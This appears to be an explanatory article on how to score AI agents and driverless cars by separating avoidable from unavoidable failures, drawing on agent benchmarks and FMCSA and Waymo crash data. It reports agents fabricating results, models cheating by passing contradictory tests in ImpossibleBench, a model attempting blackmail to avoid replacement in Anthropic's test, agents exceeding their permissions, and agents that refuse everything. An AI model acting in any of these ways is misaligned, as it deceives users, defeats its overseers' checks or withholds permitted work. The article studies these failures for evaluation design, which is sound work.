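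Lee also asked when the failed runs went wrong. For each task, he listed the tools used in most of the successful runs by other companies' models, then measured how closely each run matched the list. Successful and failed runs matched it about equally well halfway through, and differed clearly only after about three-quarters of the run. Lee concludes that agents drift off course gradually. He estimates that restarting the worst-matching third of runs at that point would raise their success rate by 8.8 percentage points. If he is right, a reference policy that took over halfway could still prevent many of these failures. But the list records only which tools an agent used, so it would miss an early mistake made with the right tool, such as opening the wrong customer's file.

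For the 1,485 pairs with three failures, the next step is to check whether any of the other 21 models solved the task. If none did, a tester can run a stored solution with the agent's own permissions and check that its author used only information the agent could have found. If this also fails to show that the task was possible, the failure should stay undecided, because the task may be impossible, the scoring may be wrong, or nobody may have found the right approach yet.

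## What should a competent agent do when the task cannot be done?

Suppose a customer-service agent has to refund an order, but the shop's payment tool is down. Until the tool comes back, the task is infeasible, meaning that no permitted sequence of actions can complete it. The agent could explain this to the customer and pass the request to staff. It could also keep calling other tools until its time runs out, or tell the customer that the money is on its way. None of these responses produces a refund, so a test that checks only for a refund gives them all the same result.

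The tester therefore needs to define failure in two ways, as leaving the task unfinished and as doing harm, which here includes inventing a result, cheating a test and exceeding permissions. A safe stop means ending the task, without causing harm, by reporting that it can't be done or handing it to a person. No reference policy can complete the refund, but one that makes a safe stop fails only under the first definition.

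If a safe stop is always available and the reference policy can finish every feasible task, the labels are as follows:

| What the agent does | Feasible task | Infeasible task |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes within its permissions | Success | Cannot happen |
| Makes a safe stop | Avoidable non-completion | Unavoidable non-completion |
| Keeps trying until its budget runs out | Avoidable non-completion | Unavoidable non-completion, avoidable waste |
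| Invents a result, cheats or exceeds its permissions | Avoidable harm | Avoidable harm |

In a hypothetical test, 80 tasks are feasible and 20 are not. The agent finishes 72 of the feasible tasks and stops safely on the other 8. On the infeasible tasks, it stops safely 12 times, runs out of budget 3 times and fabricates a result 5 times. Its avoidable-failure rate for non-completion is 8 / 80 = 10%. Its rate for harm is 5 / 100 = 5%, because the reference policy does no harm in any of the 100 tasks. If the tester counted only unfinished tasks, the five fabricated results would be classed as unavoidable failures and be left out of the score.

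Reporting both rates also exposes an agent that refuses everything. It would do no harm, but its avoidable-failure rate for non-completion would be 100%.

### What a useful stop contains

Stopping is more useful if the agent also tries to get what it needs to continue. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose in *Designing for Doubt* that an agent should pause when it lacks something its next action requires. It should hold off on that action, say what is missing and try to get it. If a manager tells a payroll agent to give Sarah a bonus, for example, the agent should ask which Sarah, how much and why. If the agent can't tell whether an earlier action worked, it should run one limited check, then hand the task to a person if it still can't tell. If the next action would make a commitment that nobody has approved, the agent should explain the consequences and ask for approval.

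Many of these tasks become feasible once somebody answers a question. A competent agent asks that question first and ends the task only if nobody answers.

Common scoring methods give agents little reason to stop safely when a task cannot be done. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a finding that graders for web agents give zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card. They also cite the opposite fault in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, where an agent that always gives an empty response scores 38% because the grader checks only the result. A safe stop should earn credit only if the agent had a reason to stop.

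### Do agents notice that a tool is missing?

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, made feasible tasks infeasible by removing a tool. Their method, FeasiGen, started with 2,327 tasks from four tool-use benchmarks. Three models attempted the tasks, and FeasiGen identified tools that every successful run of a task had used. If every successful run had called the payment tool, for instance, FeasiGen removed that tool and kept the others.

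This produced 1,036 tasks. Two people with experience building such agents checked 283 of them and confirmed that 268 (94.7%) were infeasible. The other 15 could still be completed with one of the remaining tools.

The researchers told nine models to judge whether each task was feasible before starting it, and to reply STOP if a necessary tool was missing. The false-continue rate is the share of infeasible tasks on which a model continued. Averaged over the four benchmarks, it ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. DeepSeek-V4-Flash continued on 99.1% of the infeasible tasks from τ-bench.

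These rates are close to avoidable-failure rates, since a reference policy that read the list of tools could have stopped in every task that really was infeasible. Mistakes in the labels don't change the result much. GPT-5.5 carried on in 223 of the 1,036 tasks, or 21.5% when every task has equal weight. If about 55 tasks (5.3%) were actually feasible, and GPT-5.5 was right to carry on in all of them, it still carried on wrongly in 168 of the remaining 981, or 17%.

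Carrying on wastes computation even when it does no other harm. Runs that continued until they failed used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as runs that stopped early.

More seriously, the agent may make something up. Cheng and colleagues looked at 100 runs that they had classed as correct despite the missing tools, and 91 had gone straight to a final answer. They suggest that the models had memorised answers from public benchmarks. That may explain some runs, but for every model the paper lists as many correct completions as false continues, which would mean that every agent that carried on succeeded. Yet the paper also reports how many tokens the failed runs used, so some of the "correct" answers may have been made up.

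Splitting the work between two models reduced the false-continue rate considerably. A planner broke the task into steps and identified what each step needed, then an executor called the tools. Qwen3.5-122B working alone carried on in 57.8% of the infeasible tasks. With Qwen3.5-122B as the planner and GPT-OSS-120B as the executor, the rate was 2.6%. But a system that stopped on every task would score 0%, and the results for these pairs cover only infeasible tasks, so they don't show how many feasible tasks the planner would have turned down.

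### Recognising that no plan exists

In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, published in October 2026, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues tested both kinds of error. They wrote 50 planning tasks, such as stacking blocks, delivering packages and assigning patients to hospital beds. Ten were unsolvable. In one delivery task, for example, they had removed the only truck in the destination city. The language models read each task in ordinary English and could declare it unsolvable. Their actions were checked against an exact model of the task that they could not see.

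The researchers tested four models with six ways of prompting for a complete plan and three ways of acting step by step. This gave 1,800 runs, 360 of them on unsolvable tasks. The model recognised that the task was unsolvable in only 32 of those 360 runs (8.9%). It did so in 22 of 240 runs when it had to write a whole plan and in 10 of 120 when it acted step by step. Even these figures depend heavily on a few easy cases. One task, in which no gripper could ever pick up a ball, accounts for 13 of the 22.

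The models made the opposite mistake, declaring a solvable task unsolvable, only once in 1,440 runs. They could therefore have stopped much more often before needless stops became a problem.

When acting step by step, the agents usually ended an unsolvable task by attempting an action that the rules didn't allow at that point. The study counts this as a safety violation because it could be unsafe in a real hospital or warehouse. But these agents were poor at keeping track of what they were allowed to do, and about two-thirds of their step-by-step runs on solvable tasks ended the same way, so the impossibility of the task can't be the main cause.

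The four models came from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 families, which are old and don't produce long reasoning before they answer. The researchers chose them because other people had designed the prompting methods for such models. FeasiGen's results for newer models are a better guide to current agents. Those models also did better, but the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

### An option to abort can reduce cheating

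Failing to stop does more damage when the agent can make an impossible task look finished. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often this happens in programming. They changed the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification. In one version, they changed a single expected answer, so that a test might require 5 where the specification implies 4. In the other, they kept the original test and added a second that expected a different answer for the same input.

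These contradictions are deliberate, unlike the accidental faults in SWE-bench Verified, from which some of the tasks came. For those tasks, the researchers kept only changes that made the original fix fail. They told the agents to put the specification first, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Passing therefore meant violating the specification, so the benchmark counts every pass as cheating.

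On the 349 SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of those with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It cheated on only 2.9% of a set of shorter programming problems with one changed answer. On the shorter problems with contradictory tests, switching from a loose instruction to the strict one cut its cheating rate from 92% to 1%.

An agent in the main test had to complete a fixed number of turns and could not hand the problem to anybody. After each failed submission, the program listed the tests that had failed. The cheating was still avoidable, because the agent could have submitted code that followed the specification and let the tests fail.

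Zhong and colleagues then added an option to flag the task for a person, which ended the run immediately. With contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. The option also slightly lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks.

Bouke (2026) points out in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* that the benchmark never recorded flags as a separate outcome. The drop of 45 percentage points for GPT-5 therefore doesn't mean that 45% of runs ended in a flag, since some agents may have kept working honestly and failed. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may also cheat at quite different rates. The experiment does show that a developer can prevent much of the cheating without changing the model, which makes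 those failures avoidable under the other-settings definition too.

Offering an exit doesn't always have such a large effect. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 scenarios in which a harmless request left out something important. One language model simulated the tools, and another scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

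| Instruction | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may quit at any time | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| The agent must quit if it can't rule out harm or needs more information | +0.40 | −0.03 |

Individual models varied widely around the averages. Under the stricter instruction, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of scenarios, and its safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2 with almost no loss of helpfulness. GPT-4o also became much safer, but its helpfulness score fell by about a quarter. Llama 3.1 8B never quit, and its safety score fell slightly.

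Quitting reduced helpfulness so little partly because the agents weren't achieving much before. Without the option to quit, most scored about 1 out of 3 or less for helpfulness. A more capable agent would lose more helpfulness by stopping unnecessarily.

### Reports often leave out feasibility and stopping

Applying the table of outcomes to a real incident requires knowing whether the task was feasible and whether the agent tried to stop. Bouke audited 22 public incidents in which agents acted or tried to act outside their permitted scope, along with 102 agent safety evaluations. All date from January 2025 to September 2026.

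The task was infeasible in six of the incidents. The reports on nine others don't give enough information to tell. Thirteen reports describe an agent that carried on instead of stopping, and five don't mention stopping.

Thirteen out of 22 is not an estimate of how often agents carry on. An agent that recognises an impossible task and hands it to a person causes no incident, so it never enters such a list. The evaluations could supply the missing cases, but most don't record them:

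| How the evaluation treats a safe stop | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Records it as a separate outcome | 26 |
| Records it partly | 11 |
| Counts it as a failure | 6 |
| Doesn't record it | 58 |
| Unclear | 1 |

In the nine incidents where it is unknown whether the task could be done, an outsider can't tell whether the agent could have avoided failing to complete it. The act outside the agent's scope is easier to label, because it was avoidable whether or not the task could be done, as long as the agent could have stopped safely.

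### What if every way to the goal is harmful?

Some tests remove all the harmless ways to reach a goal. In May 2025, Anthropic published the results of such a test on its model Claude Opus 4. At a fictional company, the model learned from emails that another AI system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair (Fortune, 2025). The testers also prompted it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. It could accept being replaced or attempt blackmail. According to eWeek's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced*, it attempted blackmail in 84% of runs, even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values.

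The model could have done nothing. In the story, it would then have lost its place in the company and any goal that depended on staying there, but it would not have hurt the engineer or anyone else. The blackmail was therefore avoidable harm, because a reference policy that accepts replacement never commits it. *Thought Branches* (2025), which classifies replies to a shutdown scenario, includes acceptance as a category, with examples such as a graceful farewell message and help with the transition.

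The model might deserve less blame if accepting replacement has a cost for it. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, blame falls by half if the harmless choice has an extra cost of N/2. It is debatable whether replacement has such a cost for an AI system, but the avoidability label is the same either way.

Critics question what such tests show about a model's tendencies. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Some of the ape researchers had unknowingly prompted the signing they hoped to see. Summerfield and colleagues want proper control conditions and fewer anecdotes. One study they discuss instructed a model to achieve its goal at all costs and told it that nothing else mattered. A model that then does harm may simply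 be following instructions.

The blackmail was still avoidable, but the criticism limits what the 84% can mean. The figure measures how often the model chose harm when its only alternative was to give up, and most workplaces offer other choices. eWeek reports that Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred ethical ways of arguing for its survival, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. A useful control would repeat the scenario but give the model someone to object to. The difference between the two rates would show how much of the harm depended on the lack of that option. ImpossibleBench made a similar comparison by adding a flag option.

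When stopping itself does harm, whether a failure is labeled avoidable can depend on when the reference policy takes over. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database, deleting each old copy as it goes, and its permission expires halfway through. If it stops, half the customers can't use their accounts, and if it continues, it exceeds its permissions. A reference policy that takes over at this moment can't avoid both failures, but one that takes over before the first deletion can check how long the permission lasts and ask for more time, or keep the old copies until the move is complete.

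In other cases, the agent did nothing to create the danger. Suppose an agent monitors a cold store full of vaccines and the cooling fails at night. The person on call doesn't answer, and restarting the system requires an override the agent isn't permitted to use. If the agent can't reach anyone else, it can't save the vaccines within its permissions, so their loss is unavoidable. Using the override would be an avoidable breach of those permissions. Some people may still think that saving the vaccines would justify the breach. The store's owner can settle that in advance by permitting the override in emergencies, which adds it to the actions the reference policy may take.

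A competent agent also keeps working while the temperature rises. It can call the next person on the list, record what has happened and keep the doors shut. If a second call would have saved half the vaccines, an agent that reported the fault once and then stopped is responsible for an avoidable loss, even though no permitted policy could have saved them all.

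## Should unavoidable failures be left out of the score?

The argument for leaving unavoidable failures out of an agent's score has three premises:

1. The score should measure the quality of the agent's policy.
2. A failure that no competent policy could have prevented reveals nothing about that quality.
3. Testers can reliably identify such failures.

If all three are true, unavoidable failures only add noise. Xiao and colleagues, whose CARS program generates crashes for testing driving software, argue that a crash caused by a sudden, unavoidable intrusion is not evidence that the car made poor decisions, and that a plain collision count mixes such crashes with the car's own mistakes.

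Random variation in unavoidable failures can hide real progress. Suppose a software agent handles whatever tasks arrive over a year, and has 12 avoidable failures and 30 unavoidable ones. Its developer then halves the rate of avoidable failures, so the next year should bring about 6 avoidable failures and 30 unavoidable ones. If failures occur independently, the difference between the two yearly totals typically varies by about 9 by chance (√(42 + 36) = 8.8), so an improvement of 6 could easily go unnoticed. The difference between the two counts of avoidable failures varies by only about 4 (√(12 + 6) = 4.2), which makes the improvement easier to see.

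Excluding unavoidable failures matters less when every agent takes the same test. If two agents attempt the same 200 scenarios and no policy could succeed in 30 of them, both totals include those 30 failures, so the difference between the totals is unaffected. The raw count then ranks the agents correctly without anyone labeling failures. This is the simplest argument for giving every failure equal weight. Labels still help developers decide what to fix and help readers judge whether a raw failure rate of 21% is good or bad.

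### People are harmed either way

A city deciding whether to allow driverless cars needs to know how many people will get hurt, including in crashes that even a better driver couldn't have avoided. A score that excludes those crashes doesn't measure this. Supporters of exclusion can reply that harm and skill need separate measures. That is a good reason to publish an avoidable-failure rate, but only alongside the raw failure rate.

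The best-known crash statistics for driverless cars measure harm. Waymo compares its cars with average human drivers over the same distance and counts crashes "regardless of who was at fault". By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death.

The raw data come from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021, regardless of fault. As Waymo describes the rule, a company must report any physical contact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The order can also cover a crash that the automated car contributed to without touching anything. A 2025 amendment brought the threshold for property damage closer to the one for human drivers.

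Waymo leaves some reports out of its comparison, to match the police records it uses for human drivers. Those records don't count vehicles that made no contact or were legally parked, so Waymo doesn't count them either. This makes the comparison fairer, but it can remove a crash that the car helped to cause. For example, if a driverless car stops abruptly and the two cars behind it collide with each other, Waymo's table omits the crash.

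The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, also filtered crashes without considering fault. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), it kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. About 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged met this standard. Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers.

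Insurance claims come closer to a measure of fault. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's system had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population. These were liability claims, which other people make against the vehicle's insurer. The 92% reduction is larger than Waymo's 82% reduction in all injury crashes, as one would expect if other drivers cause many of its crashes. But the two figures cover different periods and use different benchmarks, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of leaving out other people's mistakes.

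### A driver can affect how often others hit it

The driver in front usually seems blameless in a rear-end crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the crashes of driverless cars from several companies with police-reported crashes of human drivers from 2021 to 2024. Among rear-end crashes above a minimum severity, the driverless car hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit it from behind. For human drivers the two numbers are equal, because every such crash has one vehicle in front and one behind.

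Rear-end crashes make up a large share of the remaining harm. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about 183 injury crashes, where average human drivers would have had about 1,024. Rear-end crashes account for 88 of the 183 (48%), compared with 169 of the 1,024 (17%).

If Jang's ratio applies to Waymo's 88 crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind in about 78 of them. Average human drivers would have been hit from behind in about half of their 169 crashes, or 85. Waymo's cars would therefore be hit from behind almost as often as human drivers, but would hit the vehicle ahead about 90% less often. Leaving out the crashes in which the Waymo car or the human driver was hit from behind would increase Waymo's reduction in injury crashes from 82% to about 89%. These numbers are only a rough guide because the ratio comes from a different set of crashes.

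Supporters of exclusion would say that the 89% is the better measure of how Waymo's cars drive, which assumes that a car has no influence on whether it is hit from behind. Jang warns, for example, that abrupt braking could cause more vehicles to rear-end a driverless car. A car that often brakes needlessly might never hit anything, so a score that excluded every rear-end crash could rate it as perfect.

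Jang looked for signs of such an effect in how the cars were moving at impact. In rear-end crashes, 52% of the driverless cars were stationary, compared with 65% of the human-driven ones, so the data don't suggest that unusual stopping was to blame. In other kinds of crash, the driverless cars were stationary far more often:

| Crash type | Driverless car stationary at impact | Human-driven vehicle stationary at impact |
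|---|---|---|
| Straight paths crossing at a junction | 20% | 0.4% |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 65% | 6% |
| One vehicle turns into the other's path | 42% | 5% |

These figures fit two different explanations. The driverless car may have detected the danger and stopped in time, but the other driver kept coming. Or it may have stopped somewhere awkward, such as halfway across a junction. If the reference policy takes over just before impact, it can do little from a standstill, so both kinds of crash would count as unavoidable, whereas an earlier takeover point would separate them.

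In its reviews, FMCSA, the American truck regulator, counts a crash as preventable if the law barred the driver or vehicle from the road at the time (*Crash Preventability Determination Program*, 2024). This applies even if a driver with a suspended licence is waiting correctly at a red light when a car hits the truck. The driver could have done nothing at the wheel to avoid the crash, but a competent company would not have sent that driver out.

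A single event can also contain both avoidable and unavoidable failures. IIHS describes a crash in which another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car then dragged the pedestrian, probably causing further injury. Even if no driver could have avoided the first contact, a competent one would have stopped and stayed put. A tester who labelled the whole event unavoidable would leave the dragging out of the score, the part that the car's developers could have prevented.

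### Does excluding other people's mistakes improve predictions?

If crashes that a driver couldn't prevent provide no information about the driver, removing them from a safety record should make the record better at predicting future crashes. FMCSA tested a similar idea in 2015. The agency ranks trucking and bus companies by their recent crashes, among other things, and uses the rankings to choose which companies to inspect or warn. The companies it flagged for their crash records later had a crash rate 85% above the national average.

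The industry complained that the ranking counted every crash, whoever caused it. In response, reviewers for FMCSA's *Crash Weighting Analysis* (2015) read 10,892 police reports, nearly all from fatal crashes. For each truck or bus, they looked for the "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that made the crash inevitable. They assigned it to that vehicle or its driver in 36% of cases and to neither in 61%. The rest involved the environment or couldn't be decided.

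The analysts then rebuilt the ranking with crashes from 2009 and 2010. In one version, they gave more weight to crashes that reviewers had attributed to the company and less weight to other crashes. In another, they removed the other crashes. They flagged the companies with the worst records in each version and checked their crash rates from January 2011 to June 2012. A better ranking would have flagged companies that later had higher crash rates.

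Neither change helped much. The later crash rate of the flagged companies was between 1.3% lower and 0.7% higher than under the existing ranking. The U.S. Department of Transportation also said earlier research had shown that a company's involvement in a crash, whatever its role, is a strong indicator of its future crash risk. The American Trucking Associations accused the agency of continuing to delay appropriate action, according to Transport Topics' *FMCSA Study*.

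The result is weak evidence against exclusion because the analysts could exclude so few crashes. Fewer than 20% of the crashes had any label, and only 3,613, at most about 3% of the total, had the label that led the analysts to remove them or give them less weight. Adjusting so few crashes could hardly have changed the ranking, even if every label was correct.

The analysts also used only fatal crashes, more than 75% of which had labels from police reports. Removing the fatal crashes not attributed to the company improved the prediction by 1.8% to 5.0%. This supports leaving unavoidable failures out of the score, though the gain is small and is based on about 4,500 crashes.

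The department's summary doesn't settle the question either. A count of all crashes would predict later crashes even if only the attributable third were predictive. Long hours on dangerous roads would also raise a company's count of both attributable and non-attributable crashes. A more direct test would compare companies with equal mileage and equal numbers of attributable crashes, to see whether those with more non-attributable crashes go on to crash more often.

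Another limitation is that a truck driver may have been able to avoid a crash even when the critical reason for it was not assigned to the truck, like the earlier lorry driver with the right of way. The study therefore tested excluding crashes based on the company's role in them, and some of the crashes it removed were probably avoidable.

### Who decides that a failure was unavoidable?

FMCSA nevertheless began excluding non-preventable crashes in 2020. Under its *Crash Preventability Determination Program* (2020), a company can submit a crash and its police report for review. If reviewers find the crash not preventable by the agency's usual standard, it no longer counts in the ranking that FMCSA uses to choose companies for intervention.

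The program accepts 21 types of crash, most of them cases in which somebody else hit the truck. FMCSA limits the program to simpler crashes that reviewers can judge without extensive expertise. The newest category covers any other crash captured on video.

By 26 June 2026, reviewers had reviewed 74,513 cases, according to FMCSA's *Crash Preventability Determination Program Quarterly Statistics* (2026). They found 71,446 not preventable (96%) and 1,245 preventable, and left 1,822 undecided. Companies choose which crashes to submit and have no reason to submit the ones that make them look bad, so the 96% doesn't measure the share of all truck crashes that drivers couldn't prevent.

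Large companies use the program most and do best in it:

| Vehicles in the fleet | Cases decided | Found not preventable |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 3,799 | 91.8% |
| 6 to 15 | 3,266 | 92.7% |
| 16 to 50 | 8,384 | 94.2% |
| 51 to 500 | 27,213 | 96.0% |
| More than 500 | 31,695 | 97.1% |

The difference may reflect better drivers, better choice of cases, or more cameras and staff to gather evidence. After FMCSA proposed the program in 2019, Alex Scott of Michigan State University objected that it favoured large companies and did not make dangerous ones easier to identify. FMCSA replied in 2020 that small companies would take part more once a successful review removed a crash from the ranking. The share of submissions from companies with up to about 15 vehicles has risen only from 6% in the trial that preceded the program to 11% since.

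Excluding one company's crashes can hurt another company's ranking. The ranking compares each company with others that have a similar number of crashes, so a company with no new crashes can move closer to the warning threshold because its competitors had some of theirs removed. A leaderboard of AI agents would have the same problem if developers could appeal against individual failures, because the developer who appealed most would rise even if every appeal was justified.

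In the trial, companies that had crashes removed improved by an average of 9 points on a 100-point scale. But removing the crashes had a negligible effect on FMCSA's ability to find dangerous companies, mainly because reviewers had cleared only about 2% of all crashes.

FMCSA has several safeguards that a tester of AI agents could copy. The company must prove that the crash was not preventable, and an undecided crash still counts. Anyone can send in documents that contradict a decision. According to FMCSA's *Crash Preventability Determination Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), crashes excluded from the ranking remain on its public website in a separate table, so a reader can still count them.

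### How far do reviewers agree?

The 2015 study gives a rough idea of how consistent trained reviewers are. A separate national survey of crash causes had already used the same method to assign a critical reason to 277 of the trucks and buses. FMCSA's reviewers, working from police reports, reached the same result for 249 of them (90%). Chance could account for some of this agreement, because most cases fall into two categories. If the 277 had the same mix as the main sample, two reviewers assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree nearly half the time.

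Reviewers can also agree and both be wrong if the file lacks an important fact. In another part of the study, FMCSA selected 767 crashes in which a later inspection had found that the driver or vehicle shouldn't have been on the road. Reviewers who saw only the police report, which often didn't mention the violation, attributed just 43% of these crashes to the company.

People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Crash reviewers always know the crash happened, so this bias should lead to too many "preventable" labels. To reduce it, a tester can mix in runs that ended well, stop each recording at the takeover point and ask reviewers what a competent agent should do next. A reference policy that runs as a program has no hindsight bias, but the person who sets its reaction time may. Fixing the settings before anyone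 sees the failures prevents this.

Reviewing by hand is also expensive. In 2015, FMCSA estimated that reviewing each police report would take 19 minutes and cost $26.50, and that a national scheme with appeals would cost between $3.9 million and $11.2 million a year. FMCSA's *AI and Decision Support Systems for Crash Preventability PAR Processing* (2024) examines ways to automate some or all of this work.

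Jang's study shows how a language model can get such work wrong. The model read crash descriptions that driverless-car companies had filed with NHTSA. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle. The model reached the same conclusion in only 7 of them, although it had been instructed to go by where the vehicles had touched. Jang attributes this to the companies' wording. An avoidability oracle that relies on a developer's own account of a failure could make the same mistake, and the errors would favour the developer.

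The model also judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Jang made small changes to the descriptions to check the model's consistency. Adding serious facts, such as an injury or a deployed airbag, nearly always had the right effect. But changes that should have made no difference altered the answer in about 18% of cases, and just renaming the company did so in 14%. The test covered reportability, and judging preventability is usually harder.

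Driver models avoid such inconsistencies, but somebody has to choose the model, and choosing the most demanding one in advance isn't simple. On the crashes that CARS generated, the braking rule from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety was the best at avoiding a collision and JAMA's careful driver was the worst. The order was reversed on crashes from the rule-based generator that Xiao and colleagues used for comparison, where JAMA's driver avoided 36% and the braking rule only 15%. A developer who knew what kinds of crash a test contained could pick the model that avoided the fewest, so that more failures would be excused as unavoidable.

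### How exclusion distorts the score

Even perfect labels discard useful information. In the invented test with 200 scenarios, the agent succeeded in 8 of the 38 scenarios where the reference policy failed. Those 8 successes don't affect the avoidable-failure rate. Suppose two other agents fail in the same 12 avoidable cases but differ from the first in the 38 that the reference failed:

| Agent | Failures where the reference succeeds | Failures where it fails too | Raw failure rate | Avoidable-failure rate |
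|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 12 of 162 | 30 of 38 | 21% | 7.4% |
| Never beats the reference | 12 of 162 | 38 of 38 | 25% | 7.4% |
| Succeeds in all 38 | 12 of 162 | 0 of 38 | 6% | 7.4% |

The third agent fails less than a quarter as often as the second but gets the same score. A developer who cared only about that score would have no reason to teach an agent to handle situations its reference couldn't. For a driverless car compared with a human driver, those are the emergencies in which a faster machine could save the most lives.

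Labelling errors can also cancel out. Suppose an oracle mislabels 3 of the 12 avoidable failures as unavoidable and 3 of the 30 others as avoidable. It still reports 12 avoidable failures, and the rate is still 12 / 162 = 7.4%. The score is right, but a quarter of the cases on the engineers' list are not the agent's fault, and three avoidable failures are missing from it. Checking the total against a trusted count would not reveal these errors.

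When unavoidable failures are much more common than avoidable ones, even a small error rate does a lot of damage. If an oracle gets one label in ten wrong in each group, it reports on average

12 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 10.8 + 3 = 13.8

avoidable failures, of which 3 (22%) are mistakes. With 100 unavoidable failures instead of 30, it reports 10.8 + 10 = 20.8, and nearly half are mistakes. As developers fix the avoidable failures, a growing share of those that remain on the list will be errors by the oracle.

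Two agents' avoidable-failure rates can also have different denominators. Suppose a second agent drives faster, and the reference policy starts from each agent's position when a conflict begins. Starting from the second agent's positions, the reference succeeds in only 120 of the 200 scenarios. The agent fails in 6 of those 120 and in 74 of the other 80. Its avoidable-failure rate is 6 / 120 = 5%, lower than the first agent's 7.4%, even though it fails in 40% of all scenarios, compared with 21% for the first agent.

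Rules that discard other kinds of runs can have an even larger effect. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, and about 71 hours if METR discarded those runs. Cheating is avoidable, so this isn't avoidability scoring, but it raises the same question of whether the remaining runs are typical. They might not be, because a model may cheat most on the tasks that it can't do honestly.

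### Ways to report more than one rate

The easiest remedy is to publish all four counts from comparing the agent with its reference. In the invented test, these are 150 joint successes, 30 joint failures, 12 failures by the agent alone and 8 by the reference alone. Readers can then calculate both failure rates and see that the agent did better in 8 scenarios. FMCSA similarly lists non-preventable crashes in a separate table, although it leaves out safe journeys.

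Publishing the counts doesn't correct wrong labels, so a tester should also have someone check a sample of both the avoidable and the unavoidable failures. Checking only the avoidable ones would miss failures that the oracle wrongly labeled unavoidable. The counts also aren't comparable between agents if each agent sets its own starting point. Every agent and the reference need to start from the same situation, early enough to include the decisions that created the danger.

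A second remedy is to use several reference models. Xiao and colleagues see disagreements between driver models as useful information about borderline cases, and would rather report them than give a single failure rate. In their main test, the three models disagreed about nearly a quarter of the crashes. An engineer could start with the crashes that all three avoided, since labeling those avoidable doesn't depend on which model is right. Agreement that a crash was unavoidable is weaker evidence, because all three models can only brake.

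Using several references also makes it harder to excuse failures by choosing a weak one. In the invented test, the agent's rate is 7.4% with the original reference and 12.2% with the stronger one, and a developer who reports both has to explain the difference.

The third remedy is to weight each failure by how likely a competent agent would have been to prevent it. If wᵢ is the chance that a competent agent succeeds in scenario i, the score is the sum of the weights of the failed scenarios divided by the sum of all the weights:

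weighted failure rate = Σ wᵢ (failed scenarios) / Σ wᵢ (all scenarios)

If every weight is 1 or 0, the weighted rate is the ordinary avoidable-failure rate. Suppose the weights are 1 for the 150 joint successes, 0.9 for the 12 failures by the agent alone, and 0.2 for the 38 scenarios in which the reference failed, 30 of which the agent also failed. The agent's failures then have a total weight of 12 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.2 = 16.8, and all the scenarios have a total weight of 150 + 10.8 + 7.6 = 168.4, so the rate is 16.8 / 168.4, or 10.0%.

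Weights keep the score from jumping when a failure falls just on one side of the boundary. They also give an agent slight credit for succeeding where the reference failed. Without its 8 successes of this kind, this agent's rate would be 18.4 / 168.4 = 10.9%. But the weights have to come from a model of how a population of competent agents would perform, and nobody has such a model for most software tasks. A single weighted figure is also harder to check than four counts. If a tester uses a weighted figure at all, it should supplement the counts.

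The cost of labelling need not prevent any of this, because reviewers can label a random sample. At FMCSA's 2015 price per report, reviewing 2,000 failures would cost $53,000, while reviewing 200 of them would cost $5,300. If reviewers judged 60 of the 200 avoidable (30%), the share among all 2,000 would probably be within about 6 percentage points of that, apart from labelling errors. The sample has to be random, and the developer shouldn't choose it.
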